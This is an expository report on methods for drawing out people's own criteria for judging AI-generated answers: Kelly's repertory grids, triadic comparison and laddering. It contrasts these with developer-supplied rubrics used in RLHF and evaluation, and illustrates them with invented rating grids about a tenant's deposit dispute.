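# Eliciting Raters' Own Criteria for Judging AI Outputs: Repertory Grids, Triadic Comparison and Laddering

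## Who chooses the criteria when people judge AI outputs

Eliciting raters' own criteria means finding out which qualities people already attend to when they judge the output of an AI system. A rater is anyone who makes such a judgement, such as a user, a paid annotator, or a physician or lawyer hired for their expertise. Developers usually choose the criteria themselves. They decide that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless, write down what those words mean, and ask raters to apply them. Psychology, anthropology and market research have long had methods for getting the criteria from the person judging. In a repertory grid, a person rates a set of things on contrasts they have put into words themselves. In a triadic comparison, they look at three things and say which is the odd one out. In laddering, an interviewer keeps asking them why a given contrast matters. The American psychologist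 George Kelly set out the theory behind the grid in 1955, and much of the vocabulary still comes from him.

### How human judgement enters AI development

Training a language model on large amounts of text does not settle which of two fluent answers a person would prefer, so developers collect human judgements, the simplest of which are ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model built to follow users' instructions. Contractors from a team of about 40 scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also answered eleven yes-or-no questions that the researchers had chosen, such as whether the answer made up facts or expressed a moral judgement. The researchers had at first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped this question because it forced contractors to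 speculate about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one the rater chose. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers judged which of two answers was more helpful or, in a separate subset, more harmless. Each entry holds the prompt, both answers and the label, but not the crowdworker's reason for the choice. In some preference datasets, language models make the judgements. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists a training mix of eight sources. The largest, with 340,025 samples, consists of judgements by the language model GPT-4 that focus on instruction-following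 and truthfulness.

People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would say. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model learned from these pairs to give any answer a single score. The difference between two scores equals the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first answer to the second. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means that the contractor would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The training algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores higher, so whatever the contractors cared about reaches the language model as one number per answer.

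The OpenAI researchers acknowledged their own part in that number. They wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they said they were aligning the model to, among other things, "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

Since then developers have increasingly used rubrics, written lists of criteria that often carry weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and distinguishes rubrics that give each of several dimensions its own score from those that break quality down into yes-or-no statements. A model judge, meaning a language model that applies the rubric or picks the better of two outputs, can then do the scoring, but someone still has to write the rubric. For HealthBench, a test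 of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten for each. That is expensive, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes a shift from fixed rubrics towards ones that a model generates for each prompt.

Prompts may give the model that generates the criteria a role. One prompt in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) tells the model to act as a senior domain expert and write up to ten questions beginning "Does the response...", with a weight of 3 for matters such as factual errors and 1 for minor polish. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates criteria without human preference labels or human-written rubrics. Scores from its rubrics agreed 9% better with scores from expert-written rubrics than the best rival automatic method's scores did. This is a good result if the experts' criteria are the right ones, but it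 doesn't show whether the people who will use the answers would have chosen the same criteria.

Chen and colleagues mention some exceptions to this pattern. ARCANE draws out stakeholders' preferences through dialogue and turns them into a rubric, and several other methods infer criteria from pairs people have already judged. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the second kind, and its annotation guidelines show how much a designer can decide before a rater chooses anything. Sixteen annotators, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports. The researchers told them to consider alignment with the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence, and listed good and bad signs for each. Before starting, every annotator had to agree with the researchers'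 own labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Annotators also typed a sentence or more giving the main reason for each choice. These remarks are the closest the procedure comes to recording the annotators' own criteria, though annotators wrote them after studying the four dimensions. The researchers used the remarks for auditing but not for training.

### Kelly's personal constructs

Kelly thought of people as something like scientists. As Winter (2026) summarizes the theory in *Personal Construct Psychology*, people form expectations about what will happen, test them, and revise them or try to protect them when events contradict them. These expectations rest on personal constructs, which are contrasts a person uses to tell things apart, such as "exciting / dull". The two ends of a construct are its poles. Only a few of Kelly's claims about constructs matter for the methods in this report.

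The second pole of a construct carries part of its meaning. Fransella, Bell and Bannister (2004), in *A Manual for Repertory Grid Technique*, point out that calling someone honest denies that she is a crook, not that she is a battleship. It is up to each person to say which contrast they have in mind. One rater may oppose "short" to "padded" and another to "thorough". Both will call the same answer short, the first as praise and the second as a complaint. Kelly did not prove that all thought has this two-sided form, but was "simply assuming that this is the way people do, in fact, think" (quoted in Shaw and Gaines, *Kelly's "Geometry of Psychological Space" and Its Significance for Cognitive Modeling*).

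Each construct also applies only to a limited set of things, which Kelly called its range of convenience. For example, "antique / modern" applies to furniture but not to numbers. Fransella and colleagues imagine a man who applies "attractive / unattractive" only to women. If a researcher makes him sort everyone he knows, he may put all the men under "unattractive", and the results will then show links between constructs that he does not make himself. A rater faces the same problem when they have to score a birthday poem on "cites sources I can check".

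People differ in their constructs but share some of them, especially, Winter notes, when they have a similar cultural background. A shared construct can hide differences in what people associate with it. In a 1967 study cited by Fransella and colleagues, supporters of both the Labour and Conservative parties in Britain associated being proud of being British with voting Conservative. But Labour supporters also associated that pride with being prejudiced, while Conservative supporters associated it with the opposite. Two raters who both say that an answer "sounds confident" may likewise associate that with different qualities.

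Fransella and colleagues insist that a construct is "a discrimination, not a verbal label". People can sort things consistently without having a phrase for the distinction they are making, and the phrase they give in an interview sometimes describes it poorly.

None of this requires a researcher to accept the whole theory, which has declined in universities. Winter reports that a new generation has generally not replaced its leading academics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Fransella and colleagues would prefer that grids be used within the theory, but concede that insisting on this would be illogical. They ask only that users know the assumptions and state them.

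### Three answers to a tenant

This example is invented, including the rater's remarks and scores. A tenant has moved out, the landlord is keeping the deposit, and the tenant asks an AI system what to do. Answer A explains over six paragraphs how deposits work, says the tenant should have photographed the flat before leaving, and recommends a lawyer. Answer B asks what reason the landlord gave and provides a short letter requesting an itemised list of deductions. Answer C calls the landlord a thief, tells the tenant to stop being a pushover, and provides a letter threatening court.

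Each answer is an element, the general term for a thing being compared, and the three together form a triad. An interviewer shows them to a rater and asks how two are alike and different from the third. The rater replies that B and C give her something she can send, whereas A leaves her to work it out. This contrast is one construct. When the interviewer repeats the question, she groups A with C because she feels that both lecture her, whereas B talks to her as an equal. The third time, she separates C, which she says picks a fight, from the other two, which she says keep things civil. These are elicited constructs because they come from the rater. If the interviewer had asked her to score the answers for helpfulness, helpfulness would have been a supplied criterion, meaning one that comes from the researcher or designer.

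She then rates every answer on every construct, from 1 at the left-hand pole to 5 at the right-hand pole. The table of her ratings is a repertory grid.

| Left pole (1) | A | B | C | Right pole (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves me to work it out | 1 | 5 | 4 | gives me something I can send |
| lectures me | 1 | 5 | 2 | talks to me as an equal |
| picks a fight | 4 | 5 | 1 | keeps things civil |

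Laddering starts from a single row of the grid. The interviewer might ask a rater why it matters that an answer talks to her as an equal, and she might say that she stops reading when she feels told off. Asked why that matters, she might say that she wants to deal with her landlord without depending on anyone. The interviewer can also ladder downwards, towards detail, by asking how she can tell that an answer is lecturing her. She might say that it lists things she ought to have done earlier, which another person could look for in the text. Fransella and colleagues credit Hinkle with the early description of laddering, in 1965, and mention a later author, Jankowicz, who described both directions.

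Researchers have used the same layout to record a specialist's distinctions for expert systems, which are programs meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions. Shaw and Gaines show one such grid. Its elements are 14 patients, and its six constructs are contrasts that a contact lens prescriber draws between them, such as reduced or normal tear production.

### Dimensions, weights and positions

Suppose a second rater reads the same answers and prefers A, where the first preferred B. The second rater may be using a different dimension, perhaps "covers every possibility / leaves gaps", and may not notice the lecturing. Or both raters may notice the same things, but the second gives little weight to tone and a lot to the advice about a lawyer. They may also agree on the dimensions and weights but place answer A differently, because one reads it as a scolding and the other as a friendly warning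 for next time. These disagreements call for different remedies, but the preference pair is the same in all three cases.

Procedures for collecting judgements differ in which of these matters they leave to the rater. In *PADMÉ* (2026), annotators compare two conversations with an AI agent on one named criterion and must ignore everything else, so a conversation in which the agent fails at its task can still win. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a study in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, paid one cent a comparison, were also given the weights, which were equal for helpfulness and verbosity (0.7071 each). OpenAI's researchers set the order of priority, putting helpfulness to the user first in training but asking contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Lv and colleagues fixed no weights because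 they wanted to capture how people trade off the four dimensions, but they supplied a ranking for cases where the dimensions conflicted.

| Procedure | Who picks the dimensions | Who sets the weights | Who places the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | researchers | researchers, as an order of priority | contractors |
| Lv and colleagues | researchers | annotators, with the researchers' tie-break order | annotators |
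| *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* | researchers | researchers | crowdworkers |
| *PADMÉ* | researchers | researchers, all on one criterion | annotators |

Giving raters a dimension does not guarantee that they use it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so that one word covers three dimensions. Asking the same people again will not expose the problem, because each can be consistent in their own reading of the word. The remedies that Ghafouri and colleagues list include qualitative study of how annotators interpret the criteria, and a grid interview is one way to do it.

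A grid covers two of the three matters: its rows are the rater's dimensions, and its cells show where each output falls on them. Neither the grid nor statistics on its ratings show how much weight the rater gives each dimension. Fransella and colleagues give the example of an imaginary Fred, who judges 100 people and finds 28 of the 30 with cold eyes to be mean with money. The correlation of 0.61 between the two constructs may reflect how Fred sees people more than any real link between eyes and meanness, but it does not show which construct matters more to him. In the tenant's case, the interviewer would have to ask a further question, such as whether the rater would put up with a lecture if it came with a letter she could send.

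## Deciding whether to elicit criteria or supply them

Interviewing raters about their own constructs takes longer than giving them a list of criteria, and it isn't always worth the time. The choice depends first on what the judgements are for. Supplying criteria suits a developer who wants to know whether this month's model makes fewer dosage errors than last month's, because the criterion is already known and raters need to apply it the same way both times. Eliciting criteria is more useful when the developer doesn't have one yet, such as when trying to learn why tenants stop reading a chatbot's advice halfway through. The choice also depends on whether raters can see the quality in question, how well the developer already knows what raters pay attention to, and how many people have to use the same scale.

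### The case for each

Supplied criteria make scores comparable. If 500 raters score the same criterion, a researcher can average their scores, compare two models and repeat the exercise a year later. Comparing raters' own constructs first requires deciding whether one person's "preachy / friendly" is the same as another's "lectures me / talks to me as an equal", which reintroduces the researcher's judgement. A supplied list also takes little work, because one team writes it once.

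Supplied criteria can cover what raters cannot see. In the invented example, none of the tenant's three constructs concerns whether the letter gets the law right. She may care about that most, but she can't tell which answers get it right, so it doesn't come up when she compares them. A developer must meet other criteria whether or not raters notice them, such as keeping patients' names out of a summary.

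Eliciting criteria removes a step of interpretation. When a researcher supplies a word, the rater has to interpret it, and the researcher then has to interpret the rating. When the word comes from the rater, only the second step remains, and an interviewer can ask what she meant. Raters can understand the same supplied word differently. In 1968, Carter and colleagues asked 135 teachers for the opposite of "rugged", and 44 said "smooth", 17 said "soft", and only six said "delicate", the opposite printed on the semantic differential, a standard set of rating scales. Elicitation can also turn up a quality that nobody on the development team had thought of, which raters scoring a supplied list would have no place to mention.

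### The dispute in construct psychology

Psychologists who worked with grids argued from the 1960s onwards about whether to elicit constructs or supply them. Fransella and colleagues treat the choice as one of several design decisions, like the length of the rating scale, that can change a grid's results. Don Bannister, who co-wrote their manual, had dismissed the question in 1973 as a pseudo-problem. He argued that the researcher may provide the label, but the person who uses it can only attach one of their own constructs to it. In his view, people will use a supplied label as well as their own if it is in ordinary language and touches on something that matters to them. But a researcher has to know people fairly well to pick labels that matter to them, and elicitation is one way of getting to know them.

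Much of the evidence concerns how extremely people rate, assuming that they use the ends of a scale more when a construct means something to them. Cromwell and Caldwell (1962) had 44 students rate acquaintances on six constructs of their own and six from other students, and found that they rated more extremely on their own. Landfield (1965) found the same when therapy clients rated themselves on their own constructs and on their therapists'. Delia and colleagues (1971) reported that people also differentiated more on their own constructs, which is closer to what a developer wants from a rater than extreme ratings are.

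But Warr and Coffman (1970) found almost no difference in how extremely 31 students at the University of Sheffield rated twelve people on twelve elicited and twelve supplied constructs. Warr and Coffman had chosen the supplied constructs to cover how good, how strong and how active someone is. Fransella and colleagues point out that these broad dimensions apply to a very wide range of things, which may be why they suited everyone. Bender suggested another explanation in 1974, that the constructs elicited in the Sheffield interviews mattered little to the students. In an earlier study, Bender had found that 52 students spread their ratings more widely on their five most important constructs than on their five least important.

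Extreme ratings are weak evidence. A bored rater may use the ends of the scale to finish quickly. On some constructs the middle is best, so a rater who puts an answer halfway between "blunt" and "flattering" may be praising it.

Research on how well people understand each other gives elicitation better support. In *Differentiation and Sociality in Terms of Elicited and Provided Constructs*, 30 undergraduates who had not met before interacted briefly in pairs, then tried to infer their partner's self-ratings. They were more accurate on constructs elicited from the partner than on supplied ones (p < 0.005). This matters for judging AI outputs because another person or a model judge usually has to apply the rater's criteria later. However, inferring how a new acquaintance sees themselves is a different task from predicting how they would score a chatbot's answer.

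Overall, these studies show a modest advantage for elicited constructs, though a well-chosen supplied list can erase it. They concern judgements of people rather than texts.

### What experts, lay users and models write

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared the criteria that different groups write for AI outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help with nutrition or mathematics. Each person read three prompts from their field, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each prompt and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models went through the same two stages. If the lay users represent the people an assistant serves, their criteria are the ones a developer would elicit,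 and the experts' or models' criteria are similar to what the developer would otherwise supply.

For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted recommendations with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% each for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. The models' criteria mostly stayed close to the wording of the prompt.

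Lay users wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe, before or after reading the answers, whereas the dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 before and 2.0 after. A developer who relied on lay users alone would have missed safety. But before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about layout, while the lay users in nutrition wrote an average of 1.8. A list supplied by experts at that stage would have left out layout, which users look for.

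Some of the models' criteria contradicted the professionals'. After reading the answers, one model added a criterion that rewarded explaining the link between refined grains and the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wrote that answers should not use the term "glycemic index". One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps. In these cases, the model's rubric would have given lower scores to answers that the professional preferred.

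The models date from 2024 and worked from a minimal prompt, so their generic criteria are poor evidence of what current models would write. More importantly, Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable scores.

People who are free to define their own criteria sometimes start from supplied ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *EvalLM*, a tool that let prompt writers set criteria and have GPT-4 judge outputs on them. Twelve participants each worked on two tasks, one with GPT-4 judging outputs and suggesting changes to the criteria, and one without this help. In both, they took about three-quarters of their final criteria from a dictionary that came with the tool. They edited 76% of the dictionary criteria with help and 17% without it, and they rated their criteria as clearer with help (6.4 against 4.9 out of 7). Adapting a supplied list is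 a compromise that takes little effort, but it doesn't show which criteria the participants would have thought of without the dictionary.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether more specific criteria help. On 19 writing and role-play requests, GPT-4's agreement with human votes was 70% when it judged overall quality, 64% when it used three general criteria from a standard list, and 71% when it first split and refined those criteria to suit the request. Broad supplied criteria therefore did slightly worse than none. But a model wrote the specific criteria rather than a user, and differences this small may not hold beyond these 19 requests.

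Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, came closer to testing what human choice adds. They compared SPADE, a program that generates criteria and checks automatically, with their own tool EvalGen, which lets a person edit the criteria first. Two of the researchers graded 100 product descriptions as good or bad. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 outputs from medical calls, each tool caught 33% of the bad ones, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five.

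The researchers had chosen EvalGen's criteria themselves, so the result suggests that people's criteria help predict the grades they give. It doesn't show whether the same criteria would suit anyone else. The two tools also selected their checks differently, which may account for part of the gap.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen. Most of them were checking a model that picked out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. One gave bad grades to outputs they did not think were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

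All nine also had a rule against hashtags, but they meant different things by it. One was happy for the model to pick out Nike from "#Nike" as long as it dropped the symbol. Another wanted it to ignore "#Nike" altogether, and worked this out only after grading several outputs. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift, which happens because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

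Later work found the same pattern. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) saw six people revise their criteria for a hospital chatbot as they read its answers. Szymanski and colleagues found that dietitians had no criteria about ease of understanding before reading the answers and an average of 4.2 afterwards.

Szymanski and colleagues also questioned what these changes mean. After reading the answers, experts, lay users and models all wrote criteria for features that the answers happened to have, such as bullet points. People may have discovered something they had cared about all along, or they may have started to treat the features of those answers as a standard. Everyone in a field saw the same three answers to each prompt, so the results fit both explanations. Giving different answers to different groups would help distinguish the two explanations.

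They advise asking experts for criteria before they see any output, so that a particular answer doesn't influence their professional standards, and asking lay users afterwards, since their role is to react to answers. They have not tried this in practice. In the meantime, it makes sense to show raters a wide range of outputs, including bad ones, when eliciting criteria. A supplied rubric also needs a trial round. Shankar and colleagues compare the process to teachers updating a marking scheme as they meet new errors and then regrading the earlier work. But the developer has to stop changing the criteria once scores need to be comparable.

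### Simpler ways of asking

A developer can elicit criteria without running a grid. The cheapest option is an open comment box beside each choice, like the one Lv and colleagues' annotators used to give their main reason. Developers can also ask people to write principles for a good answer, much as Szymanski's participants did. In free listing, a method from anthropology, people name every quality that comes to mind, and the researcher counts which ones come up most often and earliest. A developer with enough recorded choices can also infer criteria from them without asking anyone.

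Comment boxes, principles and free lists all depend on people putting a criterion into words without much help. In *MetricMate*, six participants reviewed 50 patient messages with a chatbot's replies and listed how the chatbot should behave. They could easily pick out bad replies but struggled to explain what was wrong with them, and often compared one reply with another instead. One participant stopped at a reply containing "it sucks" but could say little more than that replies "should not be like that".

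A structured contrast starts by having people compare outputs, which they seem to find easier. It also makes them name the opposite pole of each construct and place every output on it, including outputs they would not have commented on. In the same study, one participant saw the chatbot's expressions of sympathy as a waste of time, while two others saw them as empathy. In comment boxes, these remarks would look unrelated. If the participants stated both poles of their constructs and rated the same replies, the results could show whether they were drawing the same distinction but preferring opposite ends of it.

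Contrasts also miss some meanings. Rowe, who used grids with depressed people, noted in 1978 that figurative meanings are hard to capture in a grid, and came to rely more on open conversation. A comment box at least lets raters write a story or a metaphor.

None of the four teams that studied criteria for AI outputs compared their method with a triad or a grid, so their results cannot show whether contrasts would have produced better criteria. *Construct elicitation techniques and the production of interpersonal concepts in children* compares two methods, but for judgements of people. Children in kindergarten and second grade gave fewer constructs about behaviour when they sorted in pairs than when they responded freely. By sixth grade the method made no difference. It may make no difference for adults either, in which case a comment box would often be enough. Every method records what people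 say about their judgements, and other things may drive their choices.

### Choosing

A single session can both elicit criteria and supply them. In 1980 Olson gave science teachers grids with ten constructs, five from the teachers and five that he wanted to ask about. He kept his five hidden until the teachers had produced theirs, so that his wording would not influence them. The same order suits AI outputs. Raters give their own criteria first, and the researcher then supplies those that raters cannot see for themselves.

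Another option is to elicit criteria from a small group and supply them to a larger one. Reid and Holley (1972) collected 198 constructs about universities from a pilot group of sixth-form pupils, reduced them to nine and gave those to their main sample. This restores a common scale, but most raters are again using someone else's words.

| Situation | Recommended choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models, or versions of one model, over time | Supply a fixed list | Scores are comparable only if the criteria stay the same |
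| Raters cannot detect the errors that matter, as in law or medicine | Supply criteria written by experts | Lay users in the study by Szymanski and colleagues wrote nothing about diet safety |
| New kind of product, and nobody knows what users look for | Elicit, with varied outputs in view | People find some of their criteria only by reading outputs |
| Raters disagree and the developer cannot tell why | Elicit with triads and a grid | Shows whether they use different dimensions or place the outputs differently |
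| Many raters, and a common scale that should reflect users' concerns | Elicit from a small group, then supply the results | Keeps some of the users' own distinctions at a lower cost |
| High stakes and lay users | Elicit first, then add supplied criteria | Covers both what users notice and what they cannot check |
| Quick check for gaps in an existing rubric | Add a comment box | Cheap, and people can often spot a bad output even if they explain it poorly |

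## Running a repertory grid on AI outputs

To run a grid, a developer needs a set of AI answers, an hour or two of a rater's time, and an interviewer who won't suggest criteria to the rater. Much of the published advice on choosing elements, asking for constructs and collecting ratings comes from clinical psychology, where the elements are usually people the client already knows. A rater usually sees the AI answers for the first time in the session and has to read them before she can compare them.

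### Choosing the answers

The choice of answers limits which constructs can come up. If every answer sounds certain, the rater has no reason to mention whether an answer expresses uncertainty. According to *Element selection* in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, elements (here, the answers) should all be of one type, cover the whole topic without overlapping, and be familiar to the person comparing them.

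The simplest way to keep AI outputs to one type is to use answers to a single prompt. If one answer concerns a deposit and another a skin rash, the rater will probably start by saying that one is about housing and the other about health, which doesn't help the developer. A developer who cares about several prompts can run a small grid on each and see which constructs recur.

The answers to each prompt should differ as much as possible. A developer can mix models, ask for different tones, and include a wrong answer and a badly written one. Researchers have used both texts and conversations as elements. In *The User Repertory Grid Technique to Crowdsourced User Research Analysis*, 28 people compared summaries of five user interviews. In *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (2019), 21 people talked to a human and two voice assistants and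 compared them. Their constructs fell into eight themes, including the partner's knowledge and how its voice sounded. But three elements make only one triad, which leaves little room for new contrasts.

Advice on the number of elements varies. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology suggests about nine, and says a grid of that size takes one to two hours. Feixas and Alvarez, in *A Manual for the Repertory Grid*, recommend at least ten elements and ten constructs, and put the average session at 45 to 60 minutes. Shaw and McKnight (1981), in *Personal Problem-Solving and Decision-Making*, suggest that beginners who process their grids by hand use no more than eight of each.

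Six answers are enough to find out what a rater notices, but a developer who wants to compare the rows of the grid statistically should use at least ten. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation between two rows must exceed about 0.81 with six answers, 0.71 with eight and 0.63 with ten. The drawback of a larger set is the reading time, which is more than ten minutes for ten answers of 300 words each.

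The rater should not know which model wrote which answer, because she might describe the brand instead of the answer. Evaluators in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) compared outputs in random order without knowing which model had produced them. If one answer is five times as long as another, "short / long" will come up early and may be hard to separate from every other construct. A developer who isn't interested in length can ask the models for answers of about 200 words, but one who is should leave the lengths as they are.

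### Asking for a construct

Six answers make 20 possible triads and nine make 84, so the interviewer shows only some of them. For six elements, labelled A to F, Shaw and McKnight use ABC, DEF, ADE, ACD, BEF and BCF. Each element appears three times, but A is never shown with F, B with D, or C with E. For nine elements, the encyclopaedia gives 123, 456, 789, 147, 258 and 369, which uses each element twice. If the interviewer adds 159, 267, 348, 168, 249 and 357, every pair appears together exactly once across the twelve triads.

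Wozniak, Hare and colleagues (2024), in *Change in self-construal*, used the standard question with women in psychiatric mother and baby units. They showed each woman three elements, which could include herself now and a friend who was a mother, and asked how two were similar and different from the third. An interviewer can add a phrase to keep the rater on topic. EduTech Wiki's *Repertory grid technique* repeats the example of asking how two people differ from a third "in the way they go about their job". For AI outputs, the phrase could be "in the way they respond to the tenant", but not "in how helpful they are", because that would give the rater a criterion.

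The quality that the two similar answers share is one pole of the construct, called the emergent pole. To get the other pole, the interviewer can ask how the third answer differs (a difference question) or ask for the opposite of what the rater has just said (an opposite question). The two questions can lead to different constructs. Suppose a rater says that two answers are friendly. She might describe the third as businesslike but give "hostile" as the opposite of friendly, although none of the answers is hostile. Shaw and McKnight list eleven things people might mean by the opposite of "friendly", from "reserved" to "hateful".

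Two experiments compared the difference question with the opposite question. One used triads for the difference question and pairs for the opposite question, and the other used triads for both. The difference question led people to draw more varied distinctions between the elements. It also produced emergent poles that were less often positive and contrasting poles that were less socially undesirable. This favours the difference question for AI outputs, which are rarely terrible, so a scale from "friendly" to "hostile" would leave most answers bunched near one end.

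Karapanos and Martens (2008), in *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique*, describe how the difference question sometimes produces constructs whose poles are not opposites, such as "easy / powerful". A rater cannot sensibly place a product that is both easy and powerful between those two poles. In their work on product design, other constructs were negations, such as "practical / impractical", or ordinary opposites, such as "professional / amateurish". Constructs whose poles were not opposites made up 16% of the total in one of their own studies and 39% in a study by Hassenzahl and Wessler.

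An interviewer can catch a construct that combines two distinctions by asking whether one answer could be both things at once. If a rater says that two answers give her a letter while the third lectures her, the interviewer can point out that an answer could do both. The rater can then split the construct into "gives me a letter / leaves me to write it" and "lectures me / treats me as an equal".

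Karapanos and Martens also tested whether ordinary opposites form the two ends of a single dimension. Fourteen people rated three product concepts on four attributes, and for every attribute a two-dimensional model fitted the ratings better than a one-dimensional one. The study was small, but it suggests that even a clear pair of opposites may measure two slightly different things.

The interviewer should also ask what each pole looks like in practice. Wozniak and colleagues had participants describe each pole in detail and give examples of behaviour. Raters of AI outputs can give examples more easily, by pointing to a sentence. If raters get stuck, the interviewer can reassure them that most people find the task hard at first and that repeating themselves does no harm, advice that Feixas and Alvarez pass on in *A Manual for the Repertory Grid*.

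### Pairs or triads

Kelly used triads. The evidence that they produce more useful constructs than pairs is limited, although *A Sociotechnical Framework For Addressing Stigma and Designing Personalized Digital Health Products* (2024) reports that triads are widely regarded as better for this. In one direct comparison, 24 people completed one grid with triads and another with pairs, using the same eight elements and twelve constructs per grid. Triads produced a greater variety of constructs, and the two methods differed on some measures of how the constructs related to one another.

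Pairs suit long answers because a rater comparing three 600-word answers has to keep all of them in mind, and she may end up talking about whichever she read last. With a pair, the interviewer asks whether the two answers are more alike or more different, then in what way, then what the opposite would be. Feixas and Alvarez used this method with Daniel, a teacher with panic attacks. Asked about his mother and himself, he said that both were anxious, and gave "relaxed" as the opposite. Asked how his parents differed, he said that his father tended to be irresponsible and his mother was more committed.

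A reasonable compromise is to use triads for answers that fit on a card and pairs for anything longer. Recording which answer is the odd one out without asking why is a different method, and it needs many more judgements.

### Stopping, marking the preferred pole and rating

The usual rule is to stop when the rater has no new constructs to offer. Daniel compared nine pairs and had begun to repeat constructs by the last few. Some people never run out, and Feixas and Alvarez set a maximum of about twenty constructs. Reger estimated in 1990 that seven to ten triads are enough in most fields.

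Feixas and Alvarez mention a 1975 study by Shubsachs, who concluded that the constructs people repeat most often are the most important to them. In *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique* (2020), participants could not see the constructs they had already given, because the list might have led them to avoid repeating themselves or to use synonyms. An interviewer can hide the list during the comparisons and show it at the end.

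Karapanos and Martens found that people often forget what they originally meant by a construct, so they recommend having them delete duplicates and rephrase unclear constructs before rating anything. Shaw and McKnight avoid the problem by having people place all the elements on each construct as soon as they have named it. An interviewer can do both, and let the rater change her placements after she has revised the constructs.

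The interviewer then asks which pole of each construct the rater prefers. In the online workshop described in *A Sociotechnical Framework*, patients labelled one pole "less desirable" and the other "desirable", and rated forms of support between the two on a scale of 1 to 5. Choosing a preferred pole does not suit constructs on which the middle is best, such as "blunt / flattering". For these, the interviewer can add an imaginary element. Shaw and McKnight describe a teenager, Dan, whose grid included his ideal self alongside his father, a judge and a policeman. A rater of AI outputs can likewise rate "the answer I wish I had got" on each construct, and may place it in the middle.

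Raters judge the answers on one construct at a time, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Wozniak and colleagues started with the three elements that had produced the construct and took the rest in random order. They had participants rank the elements instead of scoring them, to make the task easier for people who were unwell. But ranking forces raters to separate answers that are equally good. Raters also need a way to mark a construct as not applicable to an answer.

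The interviewer should ask for an overall score for each answer before showing the first triad, so that the constructs don't influence that score. The rater's scores for an answer are relative to the other answers in the set. Karapanos and Martens cite an experiment in which people judged the same images among better or worse ones. The surrounding images noticeably affected ratings of single images but hardly affected direct comparisons. A mediocre answer can therefore get a 5 in a poor set, and scores from two grids with different answers are not comparable.

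### Six answers to the tenant

The following grid is invented. A new rater reads six new answers to the tenant whose landlord is keeping the deposit. The letters A to F do not refer to the three answers discussed earlier. A tells the tenant in plain words what to ask the landlord and includes a draft of a short email. B gives a dated plan and says flatly that the money will come back. C says that the outcome depends on the contract and the local rules, and that the tenant should have read both before signing. D talks about tenants' responsibilities and refuses to give legal advice. E expresses sympathy and discusses some options without recommending one. F has a paragraph on the photographs the tenant failed to take, then recommends an advice line.

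The rater first gives each answer an overall score. The interviewer then shows her answers A, B and C, and she says that A and B treat her as an equal while C lectures her. With D, E and F, she says that D and E leave her to work it out, whereas F at least tells her the next step. With A, D and E, she says that D and E admit what they do not know, while A sounds sure of everything. The remaining triads repeat these contrasts. For each contrast, the table puts the pole she says she prefers on the right, at the 5 end of the scale.

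| Left pole (1) | A | B | C | D | E | F | Right pole (5), which she says she prefers | Correlation with liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lectures me | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | treats me as an equal | 0.91 |
| leaves me to work it out | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | tells me the next step | 0.80 |
| sounds sure of everything | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | says what it does not know | −0.60 |
| *overall liking: low* | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | *high* | |

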